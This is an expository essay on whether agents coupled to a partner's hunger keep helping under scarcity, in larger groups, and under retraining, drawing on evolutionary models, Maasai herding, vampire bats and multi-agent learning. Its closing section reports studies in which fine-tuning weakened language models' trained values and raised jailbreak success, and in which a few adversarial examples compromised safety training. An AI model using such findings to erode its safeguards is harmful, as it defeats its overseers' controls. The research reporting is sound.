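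Over nearly 500 generations, agents in most of the five runs evolved a positive weight on seeing other prey. In one run, a lineage that sought company coexisted with a solitary one that relied on fleeing, and the solitary lineage eventually became more numerous. In a world with pitfalls instead of predators, agents consistently evolved a negative weight on seeing each other. Selection seems to have favoured sociability where company improved an agent's own chances of survival, much as a stake would.

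But the reward depends on how near another agent is, not on that agent's condition. An agent with a large positive weight would get the same reward for standing beside a starving neighbour as beside a healthy one, and it has no way to share food.

| Experiment | What agents inherit | Is there a weight on another's welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | Network that forages and shares | No |
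| André and Nolfi | Network that forages and helps | No |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Network that forages and feeds | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward network and learned behaviour | Yes, on others' earnings |
| Salahshour and Couzin | One weight | Yes, on the partner's payoff |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type set by a prompt | No numerical weight |
| Jha and colleagues | Program code | No |
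| Kanagawa and Doya | Reward weights | No, only on others' presence |

The agents built by Yoshida and Man have the missing weight, w. To put w under selection, one could let agents inherit it and compare random pairs with pairs of clones. The episodes would have to continue after a partner's death, as Sanyal's do, to remove each agent's own stake in its partner's survival.

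## Does helping persist when resources are scarce?

Scarcity can stop help in several ways. A hungry agent may keep its food, a gift may be too late or too small to save its recipient, and selection may remove the agents that give. When a shortage hits only one partner, the other may still have food to spare, but two starving partners mostly can't help each other.

### Two hungry agents

With a squared drive, an agent as hungry as its partner passes food only if its weight on its partner's drive is above 1, and a hungrier agent needs a higher weight. Suppose the helper is 0.8 below its set point, its partner is 0.6 below, and a piece of food is worth 0.1. Eating the food reduces the helper's drive by 0.15, while passing it reduces the partner's by 0.11, so the helper passes it only if its weight exceeds 1.36.

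A shared shortage also discourages an agent from helping a partner that is still worse off. In the earlier example, the helper's deficit was 0.2 and its partner's was 0.6. The table shows the effect of a shortage that adds the same amount to both deficits.

| Added to both deficits | Helper's deficit | Partner's deficit | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
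| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

When a shortage raises both agents' deficits equally, the gap between the deficits stays at 0.4, but a meal becomes more valuable to both agents by the same amount, which brings the ratio of the two values closer to 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 stops giving once the shortage has added 0.25 to each deficit. If only the partner gets hungrier, the weight needed to give falls instead, and with the helper's deficit at 0.2 and the partner's at 0.9, a weight of 0.18 is enough.

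These thresholds apply to one meal at a time, so a shared shortage may only delay help. If both agents start at 0.6 and the helper has a weight of 0.5, the helper eats three pieces of food and passes the fourth to its partner. Whether the partner can wait that long depends on how quickly food arrives.

### When no weight is enough

Sanyal tested whether stronger coupling could make up for harsher conditions. The test used the corridor task, in which the possessor has to fetch food and carry it to a passive partner, with coupling weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 under low, medium and high metabolic load. The load changes how much energy the agents use at rest and when moving, and how much they gain from food.

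The possessor helped at every weight from 0.25 up under low load, but never helped under medium or high load, even at a weight of 1. Sanyal also measured the energy of whichever agent was worse off, as a share of the set point, averaged over the episode. In the standard version of the task, this was 0.33 with coupling and 0.15 without, but it was only about 0.04 under medium load and 0.02 under high load.

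Stronger coupling was not always better under low load either. The worse-off agent's average energy did not rise steadily with the coupling weight, and the helper's lowest energy in the episode fell sharply at a weight of 1. If fitness depended on energy, selection could therefore work against the largest weight even where help succeeds.

The failures under heavier loads are harder to interpret. The possessor may have been able to save its partner but not planned far enough ahead to see the benefit. Its planner looks ten steps ahead, and in the standard task it hands over the food at step 9, which leaves little room for delay. Or the rescue may have been impossible within the 18 steps of the episode. Sanyal's partner can't move, so it can't shorten the trip by walking to meet the possessor. Because the load changes costs and food gains together, the sweep doesn't show which of them prevented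 the rescue.

If a rescue is impossible, the benefit b in Hamilton's rule is zero, and selection would not favour attempting it at any degree of relatedness. If instead the planner's horizon is too short, lengthening it might restore help without any change in the coupling weight.

### Why harshness can lower the stable weight

Selection can also reduce coupling where help works well, because a partner that expects help may do less for itself. In Alger and Weibull's model (*Kinship, incentives, and evolution*, 2010), two siblings each choose how much effort to make, and more effort makes a high output more likely. A sibling with a high output can then share with one whose output is low. They found that the stable degree of altruism is below the siblings' relatedness of one half, and that it is lower in harsh environments.

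A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the incentive. A good harvest is worth 1 unit, and a bad one is worth 0.2 in a mild environment or 0.05 in a harsh one. Each sibling chooses how hard to work, which sets its chance p of a good harvest. Its fitness is the logarithm of what it ends up with, minus 2p² for effort. If only one sibling has a good harvest, it gives until the other has w times as much as it keeps, as in the earlier case of a rich and a poor partner. Both siblings know each other's weights.

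| | Mild environment | Harsh environment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad harvest without help | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Bad harvest after a gift from a sibling with w = 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a good harvest if neither shares | 40% | 75% |
| Chance of a good harvest if both have w = 0.4 | 37% | 56% |
| Stable w when r = 0.5 | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

In the harsh environment, the siblings work hard because a bad harvest is so damaging. A gift makes a bad harvest six times larger, so the recipient has much less reason to work. If one sibling raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.5, the other's chance of a good harvest falls by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the mild environment. The more generous sibling then has to give more often and receives help less often. This adds to what it already loses by giving, so selection stops at a lower weight.

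The effect depends on whether the siblings can see each other's weights. Their efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that each does less when the other does more, so the stable weight is below relatedness (r) when weights are visible. If the weights were hidden, the stable weight in this version would be 0.5 in both environments.

The effect also depends on what makes the environment harsh. If a bad harvest stays at 0.2 but the cost of effort doubles, the stable weight rises slightly, to about 0.45. The higher cost makes the siblings' effort less responsive to the help they expect, so generosity discourages work less. In this version, a harsher environment therefore doesn't always lower the stable weight, but it does when the gap between success and failure widens.

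Among homeostatic agents, this problem could arise only if the partner can find food for itself, as in Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field.

### Pooling risk

If shortages strike different partners at different times, helping works like insurance. Suppose two herders each have a one-in-ten chance of a disaster every year. If the disasters are independent, then nine times out of ten when one herder is hit, the other is unharmed and may be able to help. If both always suffer the same drought, neither can help the other.

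Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, simulated this using the rules of Maasai herders in East Africa. Under osotua, the system of need-based gifts, herders ask only when they are in need and give if they can do so without endangering their own herd. Gifts create no debt. The Maasai also have a system called esile, in which herders keep accounts and expect repayment.

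In the simulation, each of two herders starts with 70 animals and needs at least 64. Herds grow by an average of 3.4 per cent a year but sometimes lose about 30 per cent of their animals. Pairs that followed the need-based rule kept their herds longer than pairs that kept accounts, and both did better than pairs that exchanged nothing.

This insurance is limited by how much a partner can spare. A herder who loses 30 per cent of 70 animals has 49 left and needs 15 more to reach the minimum of 64. A partner with 70 can spare only 6 without falling below that minimum. The partner would need 79 to spare all 15, and growing from 70 to 79 takes about four years at the average rate. If disasters come too often, herds never build up the surplus needed for giving. When Aktipis and colleagues varied the size and frequency of losses, every herd survived at very low volatility, none survived at very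 high volatility, and need-based giving did best in between.

The transfers also linked how long the two partners' herds survived. The correlation was about zero without transfers, 0.40 with account-keeping and 0.54 with need-based giving. Each herder therefore has an interest in its partner's survival, because it loses its insurance if the partner is ruined.

This stake can maintain generosity only if herders give when asked. Aktipis and colleagues found that neither system consistently beat having no transfers unless herders gave at least 80 per cent of the times the rules required it. The simulation measured survival and didn't include reproduction, so it doesn't show whether herders who accept gifts but refuse to give would spread. Such cheating may be difficult among the Maasai because livestock are hard to hide. Among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders, herd size was almost perfectly correlated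 (0.98) with the number of animals the herder owned.

Unlike an osotua partner, a coupled agent has no fixed reserve. It compares its own deficit with its partner's and, if its coupling weight is high, may give even when it is itself close to failing. A designer could add the Maasai condition as a separate rule, so that an agent never gives when its own energy is below some level.

### When disasters cluster

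*Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* (Hao, Armbruster and Hütt, 2015) extends the Maasai model to 100 herders with an average of four partners each. It simulates 50 years with about 500 disasters and varies whether they cluster in time, in space or in both. Disasters clustered in time hit herders across the network at once, like a recession, while those clustered in space hit the same places repeatedly, like earthquakes along a fault. Droughts cluster in both ways, since they affect one region for several years.

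Support from partners raised herders' survival by more than half. For the same number of disasters, however, the fewest herders survived when the disasters clustered in time. The arrangement of the network didn't matter in that case, because distant partners were just as likely to be in trouble as nearby ones. When disasters also clustered in space, networks with more long-distance ties did better because more partners were outside the affected area.

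Survival was highest when disasters clustered in space, but this doesn't mean that help worked best there. Hao and colleagues show that later disasters often hit places where earlier ones had already wiped out the herds, so they did no further damage. A small group of herders took most of the losses while the others' herds kept growing. Even herders with no partners had a survival rate almost twice as high when disasters clustered strongly in space as when they clustered strongly in time.

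Every herder in this model follows the same rule, so the model also shows when helping keeps herds alive, but not whether selection would preserve helping. Aktipis and colleagues expect that when everyone is in need at the same time, neither need-based giving nor account-keeping would be adaptive outside close kin.

### Hungry bats

Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, so they provide evidence about helping when only some animals lack food. Wilkinson found in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* that sharing in the wild depended equally and independently on how related two bats were and how much opportunity they had to return the favour.

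The review *Reciprocity* describes experiments that create a brief shortage for one captive bat. Researchers remove the bat from its colony, let it go hungry for a day, then return it and record which of the others feed it. *Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) found that 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, compared with the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Past help from the recipient predicted donations better than relatedness did.

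Feeding unrelated bats also seems to help a female get food later. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2015), the experimenters stopped a hungry female's past donor from feeding her. Females then received less food, so other bats did not fully make up for the missing donor. But females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received more food.

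Vampire bats favour kin more strongly when helping seems dangerous. Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, found this by making donors leave their preferred roost and descend to a lit spot on the cage floor to feed a hungry bat. Hamilton's rule predicts this shift when helping does more harm to the donor's fitness. A shortage that makes giving food more harmful to the donor could have a similar effect, so help for unrelated partners may disappear before help for kin does.

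### Selection under adversity

Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007), in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, simulated about 1,500 agents that inherited a tendency to cooperate. Agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with neighbours, used up resources to stay alive, died if they ran out, and left more offspring if they had more. Andras and colleagues ran 20 populations at each of three levels of uncertainty about what an encounter would yield. The more uncertain the environment, the more the surviving populations cooperated.

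Andras and colleagues explain this as risk sharing, but other explanations are possible in their simulation. Offspring start close together, so relatives often meet, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed. The gain from exploiting a cooperator also dropped to zero more often in riskier environments, which reduced the incentive to cheat. Because they report on surviving populations, some of the effect may come from the extinction of populations that cooperated too little.

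*Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (De Jaegher, 2019) shows that adversity can also undermine help. In its model, an environment is more adverse when a lone contributor achieves less and a second contributor adds more. Suppose each contributor gains 2 units from helping in good conditions, whatever its partner does. In bad conditions, it gains only 1 if it helps alone, but 3 if its partner helps too.

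If helping takes 2.5 from the helper, neither partner helps in good conditions, but in bad conditions mutual help and mutual refusal are both stable. If helping takes 1.5, both partners help in good conditions, but in bad conditions they can also get stuck refusing, since neither gains by helping alone. Adversity therefore makes help possible when it takes a lot from the helper, but less secure when it takes little. De Jaegher found that these effects reverse when partners differ greatly in what they gain from helping. A strong partner that used to help alone may stop if helping takes a lot, and the weaker partner may join in if it takes little.

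Two other simulations support the view that harsh conditions encourage help. In *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, harsher environments led to a long-term increase in the number of individuals who helped raise other people's children. *Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) simulated a stag hunt in which only cooperative foragers survived in the harshest environments. In favourable environments, these foragers fared worse when they failed to coordinate with a partner, unless they could communicate.

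In people, by contrast, adversity is associated with less cooperation. In *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions*, Lettinga, Jacquet and colleagues (2020) analysed the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, two large surveys, and found that people who had faced more adversity invested less in collective action. They suggest that hardship makes people put immediate needs ahead of long-term benefits, and the benefits of cooperation often come only later. Their data are correlational, and joining a collective action is not the same as feeding a hungry partner. But an agent that discounts the future more steeply under scarcity would also value its insurance less.

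### How long the shortage lasts

The energy budget in Yoshida and Man's grid illustrates why the length of a shortage matters. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and fails when its deficit reaches 1. Suppose two agents start at their set points, a shortage cuts their combined food to 0.004 units per step, two thirds of what they use, and one agent controls all of it. If meals are small and the agent in control follows the squared-drive threshold when helping, it keeps its own deficit at about w times its partner's.

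| Helper's w | Partner fails after | Helper fails after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 steps | It survives |
| 0.5 | 750 steps | It survives |
| 1 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

If the shortage ends after 500 steps, a weight of either 0.5 or 1 saves both agents. If it ends after 900 steps, only a weight of 1 does. If it lasts longer than 1,000 steps, a helper with a weight of 1 dies along with its partner, and the partner lives just 250 steps longer than it would have with a helper whose weight was 0.5. The helper would survive if it kept a reserve, as the Maasai herders do. With a weight of 1 and a rule that it never let its own deficit go above 0.5, it would live and its partner would last 750 steps.

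How selection acts on these helpers would depend on what determines fitness. If only survival counts, sharing through a 500-step shortage does not lower the helper's fitness, so any relatedness or stake above zero is enough to favour sharing. If stored energy counts, sharing lowers the fitness of the helper with a weight of 0.5, which ends the 500 steps with a deficit of about 0.33 instead of none. In a shortage longer than 1,000 steps, a helper with a weight of 1 dies without saving its partner, so selection would remove such helpers even among clones.

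Under scarcity, selection favours helping most when shortages are brief and partners take turns going short. The partner with food can then save the other while giving up little, and can expect to need the same help later. If the same partner is always short, help may still keep it alive, but the helper gets no help in return, so selection preserves the coupling only if the two are related or the helper benefits in some other way from its partner's survival. A rescued partner may also compete with the helper's relatives for food, which reduces the benefit. Shortages that affect both partners at once are worse for helping, because agents need a higher coupling weight to give when they have the least to give. If these shortages are brief, agents may stop helping and start again when food returns, with their coupling weights unchanged. In long shortages, the agents with the highest weights are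 the most likely to die without saving anyone.

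## Does helping persist in larger populations?

Yoshida and Man gave each coupled agent a single partner, as did Sanyal. With more partners, a designer has to decide how much weight each one gets, and selection may favour less weight than the agents need in order to help. For both the designer's choice and selection, the number of partners an agent has usually matters more than the size of the population.

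### Dividing a weight among many partners

The simplest extension of the coupled drive adds up the drives of all the partners:

D = D_self + w × (sum of the partners' drives)

Suppose an agent has 100 partners and gives each a weight of 0.5. If all 101 agents are equally hungry, its own drive makes up only 1/51 of the total. The designer could instead divide a total weight of 1 among the partners, so that each gets 0.01. The agent's own drive then makes up half of the total, but the agent gives only when the recipient gains more than 100 times what the agent loses.

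| Partners | Own share of drive, w = 0.5 each | Gain needed per unit of loss | Own share of drive, total weight of 1 | Gain needed per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 17% | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 50% | 100 |

With an undivided weight, the threshold for a single gift stays the same, but the agent has many more gifts to make. In the earlier squared-drive example, the agent's deficit is 0.2, its partner's is 0.6 and a piece of food is worth 0.1. With one partner, an agent with a weight of 0.5 passes three pieces of food and eats the fourth. With 100 such partners, it would pass 300 pieces before eating if its own deficit stayed at 0.2. In practice, it would get hungrier and start to eat once its deficit reached 0.325.

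An agent with a weight of 0.5 therefore lets its own deficit rise to about half that of its neediest partner. In a large group some partner is nearly always in need, so the agent may survive but will usually be hungry. For example, if each partner is starving 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an agent with 100 partners has at least one starving partner more than 99 per cent of the time.

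Acts that help many partners at once are more dangerous. Suppose an agent could repair a shared food source by using up all its energy, which would raise its own drive from 0 to 1 and lower each partner's by 0.03. With 100 partners at a weight of 0.5, the agent would value the repair at 100 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5. This is more than the increase of 1 in its own drive, so it would starve itself to make the repair.

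An undivided weight can also make it harder for an agent to learn to feed itself. If each partner's drive varies independently and as much as the agent's own, the agent's own state accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance in its total drive.

Dividing the weight avoids these problems, but the agent then gives away little except food it barely needs. With a weight of 0.01 on a partner whose deficit is 0.6, it passes food only while its own deficit is below about 0.056. At this weight, the agent values saving a partner from starvation, which cuts the partner's drive from 1 to 0, only as much as making up a deficit of 0.1 in its own energy.

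### How much weight does a larger group need?

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated how much agents must care about each other for cooperation to be in everyone's interest. In their scheme, each agent keeps a share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share agents can keep with cooperation still being each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

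Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 unit and the others gain 3 between them. With n agents, the self-interest level is 3/(3 + n − 1). Agents can keep 75 per cent of their rewards in a group of two, 25 per cent in a group of ten and only 3 per cent in a group of 100.

Despite this fall, the coupling weight required for each partner is one third at every group size, the same threshold as for a single gift that takes 1 from the giver and gives the recipient 3. In a group of ten, an agent keeps 25 per cent of its own reward and receives 8.3 per cent of each other agent's. In a group of 100, the figures are 2.9 and 0.98 per cent. The ratio is one third in both cases. But the total weight on others grows with the group, reaching 33 in a group of 100. A total weight of 1 is enough for at most three partners.

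Willis and colleagues got a different result when they arranged the agents in a circle, with each one's cooperation benefiting only the next. Agents that exchange rewards only with the neighbours they affect can keep 75 per cent of their rewards, whether there are three agents or a million. In another arrangement, each agent affects everyone, but its effect halves with each step around the circle. Agents then need to put weight only on their two nearest neighbours, and can keep about 43 per cent of their rewards even in a very large population.

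These agents also differ from coupled ones in that they exchange actual rewards, which gives each agent a stake in the others' success. Coupling changes what an agent seeks but doesn't give it any food.

### Learning in groups of seven

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the self-interest level for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used versions of the Harvest and Cleanup games described earlier, in which agents can pick too many apples or neglect to clean a river. They trained one agent alone, added others one at a time until there were seven, and then gradually increased the share of rewards the agents exchanged. They ran the procedure five times.

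In the harvest game, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven picked the trees bare. Willis and colleagues explain that a picker gets the whole benefit of an extra apple, while the group shares the later loss.

A simplified example shows how this affects the coupling weight the agents need. Suppose picking an extra apple gives the picker 1 unit but later causes a loss of 3 units for the group, shared equally. In a group of two, the picker bears 1.5 of the loss, so it leaves the apple out of self-interest. In a group of seven, it bears only 0.43, so it leaves the apple only if its weight on each of the others exceeds 0.22. In a group of 100, the weight must exceed 0.33. The weight needed rises with group size because each agent bears a smaller share of the loss, but it never rises above one third, the ratio of the picker's gain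 to the group's loss.

With seven agents, exchanging rewards restored cooperation in both games. If we convert the exchanges to coupling weights, a weight of 0.33 on each of the other six agents was too low in the harvest game, while 0.4 was enough and raised the total reward from 295 to 540. In the cleaning game, 0.4 was slightly too low and 0.5 was enough. At these sufficient weights, an agent's own reward made up 29 per cent of what it was trying to maximise in the harvest game and 25 per cent in the cleaning game.

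Putting more weight on others did not improve the results. In the cleaning game, one run became unstable at very low levels of self-interest. When the researchers trained new agents without adding players gradually, both games had the best results at the estimated self-interest level rather than with equally shared rewards. They suggest that agents learn more easily when their reward depends more on their own actions. Homeostatic agents with many partners could have the same difficulty learning.

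In one run of the cleaning game, an agent cleaned full-time and harvested no apples, but still received a share of the reward from the others' apples. A homeostatic agent that cleaned full-time out of coupling alone would starve unless another agent brought it food.

Agents don't always need to put weight on others to help them. In a third game, with five agents, exchanging rewards slightly reduced the total reward. Eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone made more of those mushrooms grow, so even selfish agents did better by eating them. The agents learned this only when the researchers added players gradually.

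In the first two games, Willis and colleagues measured the self-interest level only with all seven agents, so they did not track how the required weight changed as the group grew. They also set the level of sharing themselves. When they mixed selfish and cooperative agents in the harvest game without reward exchange, an agent always got more by behaving selfishly, however many others cooperated. If the agents with the most apples left the most copies and groups formed at random, selection would remove restraint.

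### Relatedness in larger groups

Hamilton's rule also sums benefits over recipients, so a large total weight on others can be stable. If an agent had 100 partners, all related to it by one half, selection would favour a weight of 0.5 on each partner. But relatedness usually falls as groups grow.

The standard island model has a very large number of groups, each with N adults. The adults produce many offspring and die. A fraction m of the offspring migrate to other groups at random, and the offspring in each group then compete for its N places. In the simplest version, offspring are copies of their parent.

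Two adults in a group both grew up there with probability (1 − m)². If so, they have the same parent with probability 1/N. Otherwise they have different parents, whose relatedness to each other was r. This gives

r = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

Solving for r gives the formula in Lehmann and Rousset, in *How life history and demography promote or inhibit the evolution of helping*:

r = (1 − m)² / [1 + m(2 − m)(N − 1)]

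With 10 per cent migration, relatedness (r) is 0.81/2.71 = 0.30 in groups of ten and 0.81/19.81 = 0.04 in groups of 100. The number of groups doesn't appear in the formula, so a population can grow by adding groups without lowering relatedness inside them.

By contrast, an agent's total relatedness to its groupmates rises only from 2.7 in a group of ten to 4.0 in a group of 100, and it can't exceed 4.3 at this rate of migration, however large the group. Relatedness to each groupmate therefore falls as the group grows, much as a divided weight does. If relatedness were all that mattered, selection would favour a weight of 0.30 on each groupmate in groups of ten and 0.04 in groups of 100. Both are below the one third that agents need in order to give help that costs 1 and brings 3.

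### Competition between relatives

Less migration raises relatedness, which should favour helping. But offspring that stay where they were born also compete with their relatives for places. Taylor (1992) showed in *Altruism in viscous populations* that these two effects cancel exactly in the island model.

Suppose a helper in a group of ten has one fewer offspring and its groupmates have three more between them. With 10 per cent migration, relatedness between groupmates is 0.30, so the three extra offspring are worth 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 to the helper, nearly as much as the one it loses. But the group now produces two more offspring in total for the same number of places.

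Each additional offspring has a 0.9 chance of staying in the group, where it takes a place from another. That other has a 0.9 chance of being native to the group, and the helper's average relatedness to native offspring, including its own, is 0.37. Each additional offspring therefore costs the helper 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.30 in displaced relatives. The full sum is

−1 + (3 × 0.30) − (2 × 0.30) = −0.70

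If the groupmates gained 30 offspring instead of three, the result would still be −0.70, because each additional offspring adds 0.30 through the recipient and subtracts 0.30 through the relative it displaces. Selection therefore opposes this kind of help at any benefit, group size or migration rate, and the favoured coupling weight is zero.

Taylor let the helper share in the benefit. The act then spreads only if the helper's share exceeds its cost, so in a group of ten the total benefit must be more than ten times the cost. Such an act leaves the helper better off even without counting the benefit to relatives.

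Hamilton's rule still works here if r accounts for local competition. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) proposes measuring relatedness against an individual's local competitors instead of the whole population. In Taylor's model, the helper is then no more closely related to a groupmate than to the competitors that the groupmate's offspring displace, so r is zero. When partners compete for the same places, the rule that selection favours w = r needs this version of r.

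In many fig wasp species, wingless males compete for females inside the fig where they were born. Some have huge mandibles that can sever a rival's head. West, Pen and Griffin report in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that males injured each other no less in species where competing males were more closely related. When one male spares a brother, the brother's gain comes at the expense of other males who are, on average, just as closely related.

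### What breaks the cancellation

The exact cancellation depends on details of the life cycle, and Lehmann and Rousset worked out how changing those details affects it. The table applies their formulas to groups with 10 per cent migration and gives the highest cost at which selection favours help that brings others 1 unit. A negative number means that selection can favour harming groupmates. In the two rows where adults can survive to breed again, half of the adults do.

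| Life cycle | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's model | 0 | 0 |
| Offspring compete for places before migrating | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Help comes after reproduction but before migration | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Some adults survive, and help increases reproduction | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Some adults survive, and help keeps others alive | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| Groups migrate together and compete for whole sites | about 0.33 | about 0.05 |

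Most of these figures shrink roughly in proportion as group size grows. The exception is when whole groups compete, because the figure then depends on the number of members who migrate rather than the proportion. If about one member migrates per generation, it stays near one third even in large groups. Helpers then compete mostly with members of other groups rather than with their own groupmates.

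The row on survival is especially relevant to homeostatic agents because feeding a starving partner can keep it alive. A partner that survives keeps its place in the population, which leaves one fewer for the helper's offspring. If a simulation holds the number of agents constant, saving a partner may benefit the helper's lineage less than helping it reproduce.

In *Population Demography and the Evolution of Helping Behaviors*, Lehmann, Perrin and Rousset (2006) also found that competition between relatives can be much weaker if help lets a group expand, because new members need not displace old ones. Whitlock (2011) argues that competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping relatives only under restrictive conditions. The cancellation fails when a group's effective size is smaller than its actual size, for instance because a few members produce most of the offspring. Altruism can then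 evolve, and is more likely to when migration is low.

A designer who copies agents largely controls how local the competition is. If copies of each group's best agents replace its worst, every group stays the same size, so generous groups can't spread. If copies of successful agents can enter any group, a group of helpers can supply more than its share of the next generation. The robots in Waibel and colleagues' experiments competed across groups in this way, which is why sharing spread among them when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, without a correction for local competition.

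### Helping on a network

Agents need not live in separate groups. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed each individual at a point in a fixed network. Helpers give every neighbour a benefit b at a cost of c per neighbour, while others give nothing. At each step, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves, with fitter neighbours more likely to succeed. Selection favours helping if

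b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours each individual has. Help that costs 1 and brings 3 can therefore spread on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four.

To see why, suppose a helper and a non-helper are competing for the same gap. Helpers tend to cluster, and the calculation shows that the helper has, on average, one more helper among its other neighbours than the non-helper does. It therefore receives b more than its rival but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the advantage if b exceeds kc.

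In this rule, 1/k replaces r. An agent that divides a total weight of 1 equally among its neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so if drive and fitness match, it performs exactly the acts that the rule favours. A weight of 0.5 on each neighbour fits a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, but is far too high for an agent with 100.

The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that helping has only a small effect on fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule in simulated networks of 100 and 500 individuals with two to ten neighbours each, counting how often a single helper's descendants took over. The rule was more accurate in the larger populations. It was less accurate where individuals averaged many neighbours and the number varied between individuals. In the simulations, selection favoured helping only when the benefit exceeded k times the cost, but not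 always when it did.

The rule also depends on how copying works. If individuals sometimes keep their own strategy and sometimes imitate a neighbour, b/c must exceed k + 2, so 3-for-1 help fails even on a ring. If the fittest individuals are more likely to reproduce and each copy replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours helping. In that case, a helper and a neighbouring non-helper compete to reproduce. The helper has one more helper among its other neighbours, but the non-helper has the helper as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, but only the helper loses fitness by giving it.

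Under the original copying rule, helping can persist in a ring of 1,000 agents if the recipient gains slightly more than twice what the helper loses. If ten agents are all connected to each other, selection opposes helping, however large the benefit. Adding distant agents to a network does little to hinder helping, but each new neighbour raises the benefit needed to sustain it.

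## Can retraining or competition between models remove the coupling?

Artificial agents reproduce only when a person or program copies them, so their equivalent of natural selection depends on how developers train, revise and distribute them. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* points out that selection in nature acts on whole organisms, whereas in machine learning it acts on a model's parameters, its architecture and the training procedure. The table separates the processes that could weaken helping among coupled agents.

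| Process | What counts as fitness | Does helping lower it? | Can w change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning under a fixed coupled reward | The coupled reward an action earns | No, if w is above the threshold for helping | No |
| Retraining under a new reward | The new reward an action earns | Yes, if the new reward leaves out the partner | Yes |
| Search over reward functions | The score on the developer's test | It depends on the test | Yes |
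| Competition between variants | The number of copies in use | It depends on who chooses and whom the agent helps | Yes, on average across the population |

### Learning under a fixed reward

While an agent is learning, actions that earn more reward become more frequent. In the earlier example with a squared drive, an agent with a weight of 0.5 earns more reward by passing a piece of food than by eating it. Further training therefore makes it more likely to pass, even though it loses energy by doing so.

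The amount the agent gives can still change, for instance if its partner learns to find food, but w stays the same. A fault can also stop the agent from helping without any selection, as happened when Sanyal fed false information about the partner into the coupling channel.

### Retraining and reward search

If a developer trains the same agent further with a reward that counts only its own energy, passing the food earns nothing and eating it earns as much as before, so the agent gradually learns to eat it. Yoshida and Man's agents would keep helping only because of habits stored in the network, which training can overwrite. Sanyal's agent doesn't learn, so someone would have to edit its weight directly.

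A developer might also search for the value of w that scores best on some test. In Sanyal's corridor task, if the test measured the helper's final energy, the best w would be zero, because delivering the food lowers that energy. If the test measured both agents' combined energy, the best w would be positive, because the total is 0.765 without coupling and 0.875 with it. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved also depended on whether selection used individual or group scores.

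### How durable are trained dispositions?

A disposition may outlast the reward or data that produced it. Researchers have tested this in language models, which first learn from a very large body of text (pretraining) and then go through shorter stages that shape their behavior (post-training).

Later training on an unrelated subject often weakens a disposition without erasing it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that when models with trained values were trained further on 60,000 samples of chemistry material, the values weakened in every model but remained strongest in those that had learned them from the start of pretraining. All the models also became easier to jailbreak with prompts written to get round their safety training. On one test, the success rate of such attacks rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Adding 3,000 of the original safety samples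 to the chemistry material brought the rate back to about 2 per cent and restored most of the lost values.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found even less change. After further training not aimed at their values, models stayed roughly as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training. They did not drift back towards their behaviour at the end of pretraining, although an earlier study had predicted they would.

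Other results are less encouraging. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models learned compassionate values between pretraining and post-training, and post-training then weakened those values, more in some domains than in others. The same paper cites a 2023 finding that as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviours learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours learned in pretraining are far more robust.

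The most relevant experiment used training that directly opposed the disposition. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes two models trained to give bad medical advice, only one of which had first gone through reinforcement learning on beneficial traits. On three broader tests of alignment, that model's scores fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, while the other's fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. The model trained on beneficial traits still got worse at health tasks, where the new training rewarded harm.

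Retraining a homeostatic agent with w = 0 would resemble this last experiment, because giving away food the agent could use itself would lower its new reward. Helping would probably fade in the situations that retraining covers and might last longer in others. But a language model learns its values from a vast range of text, whereas an agent like Yoshida and Man's learns to help in one small task, so the agent has much less opportunity to acquire a general disposition that could survive the loss of a particular habit.

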